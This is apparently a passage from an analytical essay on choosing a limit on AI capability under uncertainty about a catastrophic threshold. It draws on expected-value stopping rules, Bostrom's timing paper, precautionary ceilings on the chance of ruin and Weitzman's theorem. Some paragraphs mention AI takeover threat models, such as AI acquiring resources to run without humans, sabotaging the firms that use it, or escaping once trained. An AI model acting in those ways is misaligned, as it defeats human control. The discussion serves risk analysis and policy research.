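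If crossing the threshold would kill everyone, anyone alive to look back will see a history without a crossing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate the deadliest risks. In their example, a volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Humanity then survives the period in 55% of possible histories, 50% without an eruption and 5% with one. An eruption therefore appears in only 5 of every 55 surviving histories, or 9%. Survivors who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the eruption, the larger the factor, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to cause extinction. They work mainly with natural hazards such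 as asteroids, though they list AI among the threats to human existence.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of a low rate. Suppose humanity has survived twenty such periods. If the chance of an eruption were 50% in each period, humanity would survive all twenty about six times in a million, compared with about 18% of the time if the chance were 9%. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by roughly 28,000 to one. Thomas shows that this effect cancels the bias, so someone with a long record of eruptions in 9% of periods should conclude that the true chance is close to 9%. Ignoring the evidence from survival is *base-rate neglect*, the same mistake as reading a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

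Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. Unlike a human, the Martian could have seen a fatal eruption, but both know the same facts about Earth, so they should give the same estimate of the eruption rate. The argument relies on a disputed view about how to reason from the fact of being one particular observer, and Thomas expects readers to contest it. Even so, it is hard to say what a human knows about the rate that the Martian doesn't.

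This settles less for AI than an optimist might hope. Eruptions are repeated trials at an unchanging rate, so a long quiet record is evidence about the next period. A developer approaching a fixed threshold never repeats a trial, because each step goes further than the last. Humans and Martians alike can conclude from a clean record that the developer hasn't crossed the threshold yet. Whether the record also makes the next step look safer to them depends on the shape of their prior distribution over the threshold's location.

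### Evidence about AI

Most published estimates refer to a date rather than a level of capability. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, in three anonymous rounds that let them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance (95% confidence interval: 16.9% to 26.4%) that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the world could recover from some events of that size.

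Suppose the 21.5% did refer to crossing an irreversible threshold, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range starting at today's level. If AI advances four steps by 2030, the range must be about 19 steps long, with a median of 9. If AI advances only one step, the range is less than 5 steps long, with a median just over 2. We therefore can't tell from a survey by date whether the threshold is distant and progress is fast, or the threshold is near and progress is slow.

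Some studies of biological weapons estimate the risk if AI reached a specific capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the views of 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The mistake about timing doesn't undermine the 1.5% estimate, which depends on AI having the capability, whatever the date. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar estimate for epidemics caused by lone attackers. The annual probability of such an epidemic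 might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could help plan attacks and enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

Experiments can bring such forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's estimates, their forecasts of outbreak risk fell into a much narrower range. Still, these biological studies all describe a risk that rises with capability, and none identifies a point of no return.

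METR came closer to that in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It looked for two warning signs of an AI takeover: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run without human help. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, and judged that even a 20-hour time horizon was too short for catastrophe by either route. A tenfold speed-up, for instance, would need almost complete automation, because checking an AI's code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

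This is one of the few lower bounds for the threshold on a measurable scale. It doesn't cover other routes, such as AI sabotaging the companies that use it, and METR offered no matching upper bound. It also doesn't give much room for long. At the faster of the two growth rates METR considered, a doubling every four months, the time horizon would have reached 20 hours by about November 2026.

Records of past AI incidents help less because they can't include a catastrophe that nobody recovers from. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn against inferring future risks only from past ones and add that, with AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The US terrorism insurance programme already does something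 like this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. If each AI scenario also specified how capable the system was, the underwriters' estimates would help locate the threshold.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from test scores instead. It breaks a risk down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate how each of these changes as a model's scores rise, and a simulation combines their estimates into a range for the total harm. The method suits cyberattacks, where Murray and colleagues have tested it most. They also intend it to cover loss of control over AI, but for that risk the experts would have to guess the capability at which people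 could no longer recover, and the simulation would not make that guess more reliable.

Survey researchers could also ask experts directly for the hazard rate, which is the chance that the next advance is catastrophic if AI has reached a given level safely. Experts could then give a different chance for each step, without having to assume that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere. If an expert answers 5%, 10% and 20% for three successive steps, the chance of crossing the threshold somewhere in the three is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 32%.

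### Equally likely on which scale?

Spreading probability evenly over time horizons gives different results on different scales, as it does with training computation. Someone might be sure only that the threshold lies between a time horizon of 20 hours and one of 2,000 hours (about a working year).

| Spread evenly over | Median | Threshold lies below 200 hours | Limit with a 10% chance of crossing |
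|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1,010 hours | 9% | 218 hours |
| Doublings (the logarithm of hours) | 200 hours | 50% | 32 hours |

The two limits differ almost sevenfold, although both start from the same ignorance.

Some distributions can still be better than others. Changing the units doesn't change the probability someone assigns to the threshold lying between two particular AI systems, so a distribution can be tested by asking what it implies about real systems. An even spread over hours implies that the threshold is ten times as likely to lie between a five-week project and a year-long one as between a 20-hour project and a five-week one. Anyone whose main fear is automated AI research would find that hard to accept, because a system that can finish five-week projects could already do much of a researcher's job.

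Another reason to use doublings is that time horizons have doubled at a fairly regular pace, so an even spread over doublings is close to an even spread over future dates. But that regularity reflects how fast developers move and gives little evidence of where the danger begins. Someone who can't choose between the two scales can keep both distributions and look for a limit that is tolerable under each.

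## Setting the limit by expected gains and losses

A regulator who has chosen a probability distribution for the threshold's location still needs a rule for turning it into a limit. Under the *expected-value rule*, the regulator multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each limit, and chooses the limit with the highest total. A 10% chance of losing 40 units then counts the same as a certain loss of 4. The rule gives no extra weight to catastrophe, but it can justify a wide safety margin.

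### When the next step stops paying

Suppose a developer has safely reached level x and could go slightly further. A safe advance brings a gain. An advance that crosses the threshold costs the developer everything gained so far, plus the damage from the catastrophe. Going further pays as long as the gain is larger than the chance of crossing times that loss, so the best place to stop is where

gain per step = hazard rate × loss from crossing

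The economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel found this condition in the 1990s while studying natural catastrophes, and Liski and Salanié prove it under weaker assumptions.

In the ten-step example, the gain per step is 1 unit, the hazard rate at x is 1/(10 − x) and the loss from crossing is x + L. Setting the two sides equal gives

1 = (x + L) / (10 − x)

10 − x = x + L

x = 5 − L/2

In the moderate case, where L is 4, the best limit is 3 and the margin is 2. At that point the next step has a one-in-seven chance of crossing the threshold and the developer has 7 units to lose, so the expected loss equals the 1 unit the step would gain. The best limit falls to 0 once L reaches 10, so in the severe case, where L is 20, the developer should stop at once, which leaves a margin of 5.

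A limit of 3 still carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, in return for an expected gain of 0.9 units. Limits of 1 and 5 both have an expected value of 0.5 units, so someone who follows the rule has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of catastrophe to a 50% chance. Many people would find that hard to accept if the catastrophe were human extinction.

The best limit also depends on the shape of the location distribution. For the exponential distribution with a mean of 5, the hazard rate is always 1/5, so the condition becomes 1 = (x + L)/5 and the best limit is 5 − L. For the Lindy curve, the hazard rate is 2/(5 + x), so the best limit is 5 − 2L. If either formula gives a negative number, the best limit is 0.

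| Distribution (mean 5) | Best limit if L = 4 | Safety margin | Chance of crossing | Stop at once if L is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 10 | 3 | 2.0 | 30% | 10 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2.5 | 18% | 5 |
| Lindy | 0 | 2.1 | 0% | 2.5 |

The limits differ by up to three steps, but the margins are all between 2 and 2.5, because a distribution that puts more probability on a nearby threshold also has a lower median.

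Larger gains raise the limit. If each step is worth g units instead of 1, the condition for the even spread is g = (gx + L)/(10 − x), and the best limit is

x = 5 − L/(2g)

If each step is worth 4 units, the limit in the severe case rises from 0, an immediate stop, to 2.5. Doubling both the gain and the loss doesn't change the limit, since only the ratio L/g matters. With an even spread and steady gains, the expected-value rule never sets the limit above the median of 5, however small L becomes, because crossing the threshold always wipes out the gains.

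The condition can give the wrong limit when the hazard rate falls. Take the person who thinks there is a 30% chance that no threshold exists and spreads the other 70% evenly over the ten steps. With L at 4, the condition gives a limit of about 5.1, with an expected value of 1.9 units. But a developer who survives all ten steps knows there is no threshold and can keep going safely. If at least 16 steps are available, each worth 1 unit, taking them all has a higher expected value than stopping at 5.1, despite a 70% chance of catastrophe. Liski and Salanié's assumption that the hazard rate never falls rules out this case.

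### Why a developer who has gone too far should not turn back

Suppose a developer in the moderate case has already reached 4, one step past the best limit. The hazard rate is 1/6 and the loss from crossing would be 8, so the expected loss from another step is 1.33 units, more than the step is worth. The developer should stop at 4 but not go back to 3, which would give up a unit without making anything safer, because the threshold is now known not to lie between 3 and 4.

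Tsur and Zemel found the same pattern for pollution. If pollution is below the stopping point, a planner should let it rise to that point. If it is above, the planner should hold it steady, unless it is so high that it would be worth reducing even without any risk of catastrophe. The right policy is therefore to hold pollution steady across a range of levels. Two countries with identical beliefs and values could rightly stop at different levels because one had already let pollution rise further without causing a catastrophe.

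This conflicts less than it seems to with MIRI's proposal to hold AI below the existing frontier. Existing models haven't caused a catastrophe, but with better algorithms, developers could build far more capable models under a cap set at the frontier's present compute. Tsur and Zemel also assume that a crossing is immediately apparent, which may not be true of AI.

They also assume that a safe level stays safe indefinitely. Liski and Salanié contrast this with climate models in which a catastrophe can strike in any year, with a probability that depends on the current level of pollution. In those models, reducing pollution helps because it lowers the danger in every later year. Similarly, there is a case for returning to less capable AI if today's AI could cause a catastrophe on any given day, but not if the danger lies only in reaching new levels of capability.

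### A planner who accepts a better-than-even chance of crossing

Lemoine and Traeger's 2014 working paper, *Watch Your Step*, adds a tipping point at an unknown temperature to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the world economy and climate. A planner decides each year how much the world consumes, invests and spends on cutting emissions. After each temperature rise that doesn't trigger the tipping point, the planner revises the estimate of its location.

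Lemoine and Traeger modeled two kinds of tipping point. One makes the climate more sensitive, so that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. The other makes oceans and forests absorb less carbon dioxide, cutting its flow out of the atmosphere by 25%, 50% or 75%. They first worked out the best policy for the world after tipping, then used it to calculate how much the planner should spend to avoid tipping.

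Adding tipping points to a model introduces two further harms from emissions. First, more warming raises the chance of crossing a tipping point, which is the effect represented by the term in Tsur and Zemel's condition. Second, emissions made before the crossing may do more harm after it, because they remain in the air when the world is more sensitive to them.

Without a tipping point, the best policy lets warming peak at 3.3°C. The sensitivity tipping point lowers the peak to 2.8°C in its strongest version and 3.0°C in its weakest. The carbon-absorption versions lower it to between 3.0°C and 3.2°C. Adding a tipping point raises the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to at most $14 per ton of carbon dioxide.

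A peak of 2.8°C is above the median estimate of the threshold, which is 2.5°C in the main version of the model, so the safety margin is negative. By Lemoine and Traeger's formula, a world that warmed from its 2005 level to 2.8°C would have about a 58% chance of crossing the threshold on the way. The planner accepts this risk because crossing is harmful but survivable. People still have an economy afterwards, and they respond by cutting emissions sharply. In the ten-step example, the limit stays at or below the median because crossing destroys every gain. Someone who expects AI catastrophes to be like Lemoine and Traeger's tipping points therefore has little reason to keep a wide margin. If they expect extinction instead, they can still use the method, but not the margin it gives here.

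### What another year of growth is worth

The ratio of loss to gain has so far been an assumption. The economist Charles Jones tried to work it out for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant chance of human extinction each year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that the result depends strongly on *diminishing marginal utility*, the tendency of extra consumption to add less to people's well-being as they get richer.

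In a simple version, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year adds 10% of a year's consumption to each later year. It also adds a 1% chance of losing each of those years, an expected loss worth 6% of a year's consumption, so the planner should carry on. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

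| How well-being grows | When to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the one before | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |

In the first row, the ratio of the value of a year of life to consumption starts at six and rises by 0.1 each year, so it reaches ten after 40 years. In the second row, the ratio equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it reaches ten when c is 11/7.

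The two planners agree about the technology and its dangers but disagree about how much a rich person gains from becoming richer still. That disagreement alone changes the acceptable chance of extinction more than sevenfold. If the main benefit of AI is wealth, it is therefore generous to assume that every step brings equal gains, as in the ten-step example. A developer should stop sooner if later steps are worth less than earlier ones.

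Jones found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, which makes it harder to justify risking lives for it. Longer life can be weighed directly against that risk, because years of life gained and years of life lost are the same kind of thing.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish the study of extinction, bases his 2026 paper on that exchange. He thinks developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI often make, than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His reason is that everyone alive is going to die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting*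 view.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, a launch lengthens the average life when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. If it added 20 years and also made life twice as good, the cut-off would be 67%.

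In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it could be highly misleading to read the paper as calling a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation is meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed, and it treats the thousandth extra year as being as valuable as the first. Bostrom observes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, even though the bet wouldn't change their expected number of remaining years.

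This calculation also rules out stopping partway, because the patient gains nothing until the operation succeeds. Suppose that in the ten-step example the whole benefit arrives at step 6, where the chance of having crossed the threshold is 60%. On Bostrom's figures, a 40% chance of 1,360 extra years is an expected gain of 544 years, and a 60% chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of 24 years. The developer should therefore go to step 6, one step past the median, for a margin of −1. If the loss were much larger, the developer should stop at 0, for a margin of 5. In either case, stopping at 3 would add risk without any benefit.

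Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting lets safety research lower the risk, but some people die in the meantime. Let m be the current annual death rate, n the death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces p. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p = (m − n) / (m + r)

This also balances gain against expected loss, but applied to time instead of capability. Bostrom sets m at 1/40 and n at 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula puts the launch at the point where the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Faster research makes it worth waiting for a safer launch, so if the risk halves every year, the launch comes at 3.4%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the launch comes at 69%, because people would die waiting for small improvements.

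Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life only | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Discount future years by 3% annually | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
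| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years have diminishing value | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

The last column shows that some of these answers are sensitive to the assumptions. Adding a 3% discount rate changes the answer from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If the quality of life is then doubled, the answer is again to launch immediately.

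The assumed death rate is more doubtful than any of these adjustments. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of the people now alive die in the first year. But 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The average person can still have about 40 years left, because death rates rise with age. Using the actual rate in the formula lowers the launch risk from 18.6% to about 6%. Someone who faced a 20% risk, falling by 10% a year, would then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months, even if their values stayed the same and they gave no weight to people not yet born.

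Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Researchers could learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors, so a pause would improve safety most at that point. The advice depends on the danger beginning at deployment. If a system can escape or take control as soon as it is trained, developers will cross the threshold before they pause. A developer who doesn't know when the danger begins should put some probability on both cases.

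### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom calculates people's interests without asking what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. If he is right, people value extra centuries far less than the number of years suggests, and the ratio of loss to gain is far higher.

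The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related complaint in the LessWrong discussion. He argued that existing people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting only their own healthy years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. That answer works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address the wish for the world to go on, which Bostrom conceded belonged in a separate analysis that he had set aside.

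Another commenter argued that death isn't the worst possible outcome, because a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's simple model gives every failure a value of zero, so it can't represent a fate worse than death. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the condition would become 1,400(1 − p) − 1,400p > 40, and the cut-off would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

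The benefit might also be smaller than Bostrom assumes. One reader asked what would happen if only billionaires could afford the treatments. If the treatments reached a tenth of the population, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the cut-off would be 77%. Others argued that ordinary biotechnology might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime, but he thinks progress has been slow.

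Häggström's other objection is about authority. He thinks that, just as a surgeon needs the patient's consent, developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that somebody can analyse the trade-offs to inform a decision without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but consent can't wait until it is finished. The decision affects many people rather than one patient, and Bostrom himself shows that old, ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people do. A date that suits one group therefore imposes a deadly risk on another.

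### Counting people who don't exist yet

Häggström was most surprised that Bostrom left out future generations, given Bostrom's earlier work. In 2013 Bostrom had argued that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. This is true only if the future holds at least 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now.

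Far smaller numbers than these would bring the best limit to 0 in the ten-step example. In the moderate case L is 4, and adding 6 units for the loss of future generations raises it to 10, which is enough. If the future's value has no upper bound, no finite gain can balance the loss.

But counting future people can increase the gains as well as the losses. If humanity could have a long and good future without superintelligence, or could build it safely later, then stopping now would only delay the benefits, while crossing the threshold would destroy that future, so the ratio of loss to gain becomes enormous. If a good future depends on superintelligence and delay might permanently prevent it, counting future people also raises the value of each step. Multiplying both g and L by a million, for example, leaves the moderate limit at 3. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI therefore depends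 on whether a pause could become permanent, which matters far more to future people than how long it lasts.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) considers timing for humanity as a whole. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human minds can.) While people wait for safer AI, a war, an engineered disease or something else might destroy humanity. The chance of extinction from these other causes therefore replaces individual death rates in the timing formula. If that chance is 0.1% a year, safe superintelligence would remove it, and research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, humanity should launch when the AI risk falls to about 0.9%. Starting from a 20% risk, it would wait 29 years, compared with 8 months on Bostrom's original figures.

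Binder was nonetheless surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the chance of extinction from other causes is as high as 0.5% a year, for example, the same formula gives a launch at a 4.5% risk. Binder also worried that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept more risk than humanity should, and that better safety techniques might therefore tempt them to launch earlier.

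Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether ordinary people care much about distant generations. As evidence that they don't, one cited falling birth rates, slow action on climate change and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone lived happily but nobody could have children.

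Even a little concern for future generations makes the wait before launch much longer. A commenter reran Bostrom's simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch, by Bostrom's formula, fell from about 19% to 6%.

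## Putting a ceiling on the chance of ruin

In the moderate ten-step case, a developer who follows the expected-value rule accepts a 30% chance of catastrophe, because under that rule a large enough gain makes up for any finite loss. Someone who objects to this can first cap the chance of ruin, then weigh gains only among the options that stay under the cap. *Ruin* means an unrecoverable loss, one that no later gain can make up for.

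Small risks of ruin compound. If a hundred people each take a 1% risk of death once, about 99 of them survive. If one person takes the same risk a hundred times, the chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The average over many people is a poor guide to what happens to one person over time, because a person who dies in one round can't take part in later ones.

Suppose that in each round a gambler has a 99% chance of increasing their fortune by 10% and a 1% chance of losing all of it for good. Each round raises the expected fortune by 8.9%, so under the expected-value rule the gambler should never stop. After 100 rounds the expected fortune is about 5,000 times the original. This is the average over a 37% chance of having nearly 14,000 times the original and a 63% chance of having nothing. After 1,000 rounds the expected fortune is about 10^37 times the original, but the chance of having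 any money at all is about 1 in 23,000.

Ruin is certain in the long run only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If a developer faced a 1% risk and each later risk was half the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% however many risks followed.

### The argument for never risking ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from compounding in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They accept the usual cost-benefit analysis for harms that stay local. But when an action could cause irreversible harm that spreads through the whole system, they want its proponents to show with near-certainty that it is safe, whatever its expected benefit.

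They argue that a "one-off" risk that looks reasonable today will look just as reasonable tomorrow, so people will keep taking such risks until one ends in ruin. They also measure harm by how long the destruction lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they count even a small chance of it as infinite harm. Waiting for evidence doesn't help, because the evidence would be the ruin itself. Doubts about the scientific models are a reason for more caution, since a wider range of possible outcomes includes more of the very bad ones.

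Taleb and colleagues apply this to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Reactor accidents can be terrible, but they are well studied and their damage is mostly local, so governments can weigh the risks and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power. Modified crops can breed with wild plants and spread irreversibly, so they would limit the crops severely. The same test would justify severe limits on AI if a system could escape and take control everywhere, whereas governments could weigh risks and benefits if its failures stay where they happen.

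Treating the harm as infinite doesn't help in choosing a limit, though. A one-in-a-million chance of infinite harm and a 50% chance of it have the same infinite expected harm, so in the ten-step example every limit above 0 is equally bad. A limit of 0 is better only if stopping carries no chance of ruin. At the 0.1% a year used in the timing example above, the chance of extinction from other causes compounds to 50% after about 690 years. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a strict zero ceiling rules out both building it and not building it, because each carries some chance of ruin.

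Taleb and colleagues answer simpler versions of this objection. To the complaint that nothing is ever totally safe, they reply that a person who dies crossing the road doesn't kill everyone else. They treat ordinary natural variation as practically riskless because life on Earth has survived trillions of such variations over three billion years. That record is a good reason not to worry about everyday actions, but it doesn't cover nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

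They scorn the claim that the world needs modified crops to prevent famine, comparing it to recommending Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. They say hunger has other remedies, such as burning less maize as fuel. They also think it is usually wiser to remove a source of danger than to add a new technology to counter it. Someone who agreed would try to prevent pandemics directly before building a superintelligence to do it. That order is sensible, but some risk remains. When both options carry some chance of ruin, a government has to compare the two chances, and any ceiling it can obey has to be above zero.

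### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues assume that ruin is infinitely bad. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reaches unbounded losses from more ordinary premises. He assumes that marginal utility diminishes and that people can never observe enough disasters to know how quickly probability falls with severity. Allowing for that ignorance produces a *fat tail*, in which extreme outcomes stay relatively likely.

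Suppose each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit of consumption a hundred times as valuable, which matches the degree of risk aversion Weitzman uses. If each further tenfold fall is a thousand times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected value of an extra unit, and the total stays finite. If each further fall is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

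Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns how much people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Under fat tails, that amount grows without limit as the value placed on civilisation's survival rises. Weitzman foresaw the objection that an infinite answer only shows that the model is faulty. An economist can remove the infinity by assuming that consumption never falls below some floor, but the answer then depends on the floor, and nobody knows which floor is right. In the example with the fat tail, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption multiplies the answer by ten.

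William Nordhaus, who built the DICE climate model, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) checks those conditions against data. A 400,000-year Antarctic ice record suggests that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air can't warm the world by more than about 12°C, which cuts off the tail. Nordhaus also looked at falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but the worst ones were rare enough that the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were about twice what Weitzman assumes.

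Nordhaus also objects to what the theorem implies. If an asteroid that would wipe out humanity had a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of hitting Earth and deflecting it cost $10 trillion, people with the preferences Weitzman assumes would pay. Nordhaus argues that real societies tolerate a tiny chance of extinction when removing it is extremely expensive.

Nordhaus's interpretation of the asteroid example seems right to me, but the economic data are weaker evidence about AI. They come from countries that had neighbours to trade with and borrow from, and no country's record can include human extinction. Nordhaus concedes that other dangers might have the tails that climate change seems to lack, and lists "robotic enslavement" among them.

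In the ten-step example, the dispute matters less than it might appear, because a loss of only 10 units already justifies stopping immediately. Weitzman adds a reason to distrust any particular figure for the loss, since the answer can depend heavily on a value for survival that nobody knows how to measure. A ceiling on the probability of ruin can be set without a figure for the loss.

### Turning the ceiling into a limit

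A regulator can choose a probability p and let developers advance until the chance of having crossed the threshold reaches p. In the ten-step example that chance is x/10, so the limit is x = 10p. A 1% ceiling gives a limit of 0.1 steps and a safety margin of 4.9 steps.

| Distribution (mean 5) | Limit with a 1% ceiling | Safety margin | Limit with a 10% ceiling | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
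| Even from 0 to 10 | 0.10 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Exponential | 0.05 | 3.4 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| Lindy | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 1.8 |

When p is small, the limit is roughly p divided by the hazard rate at today's level, so the regulator needs a good estimate of how dangerous the next small advance is but can mostly ignore how the danger changes further out. This is an advantage over the expected-value rule, which depends on the shape of the whole distribution.

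The drawback is that the limit doesn't depend on the size of the gain, so it stays at 0.1 whether each step is worth one unit or a thousand. A ceiling also isn't always more cautious than the expected-value rule. In the severe case, where a catastrophe costs 20 units, advancing 0.1 step has an expected value of about −0.1 units, so a developer would do better to stay put. The expected-value rule gives a limit of 0.1 only when the loss is 9.8 units. It makes sense to treat the ceiling as the furthest a developer may go, and to stop sooner if the next step isn't worth its risk.

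The ceiling also has to apply to the whole advance rather than to each training run. If a regulator allowed a 1% risk for every run, the first run could advance 0.1 step, and each later run could cover 1% of the range still ahead. After 69 runs, all within the rules, the developer would be at the median with no margin left.

### How much risk to accept

Aviation has a much stricter ceiling than 1%. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026. A company that ran AI continuously under the same hourly ceiling would be allowed a risk of about 1 in 114,000 a year. In the ten-step example, it could take less than a ten-thousandth of a step, so it would effectively have to stop.

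Losing control of AI would be far worse than losing an aircraft, so a looser ceiling for AI is hard to justify in principle. But engineers can use tests and past crashes to check whether an aircraft meets its safety standard. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI takeover, so an assessor couldn't tell a company that met the aviation standard from one that missed it by a factor of a thousand. Nuclear power is a doubtful model for the same reason, if Taleb and colleagues are right that governments can weigh its risks because accidents are local and well studied.

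Researchers have adapted procedures from both industries for AI, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these adaptations. In standard risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it starts measuring, but the procedure doesn't specify how much that should be.

AI companies haven't said what probability of harm is acceptable either. They set trigger levels instead, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no authoritative set of thresholds for severe AI risk. It proposes combining test results, expert judgement and data on attacks in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. This would help a regulator estimate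 the risk, but how much risk to accept is a separate, political choice.

One way to judge a ceiling is to compare it with the risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a 1% ceiling allows about as much risk from AI as other causes pose in ten years. If it is 0.01% a year, the same ceiling allows about a century's worth.

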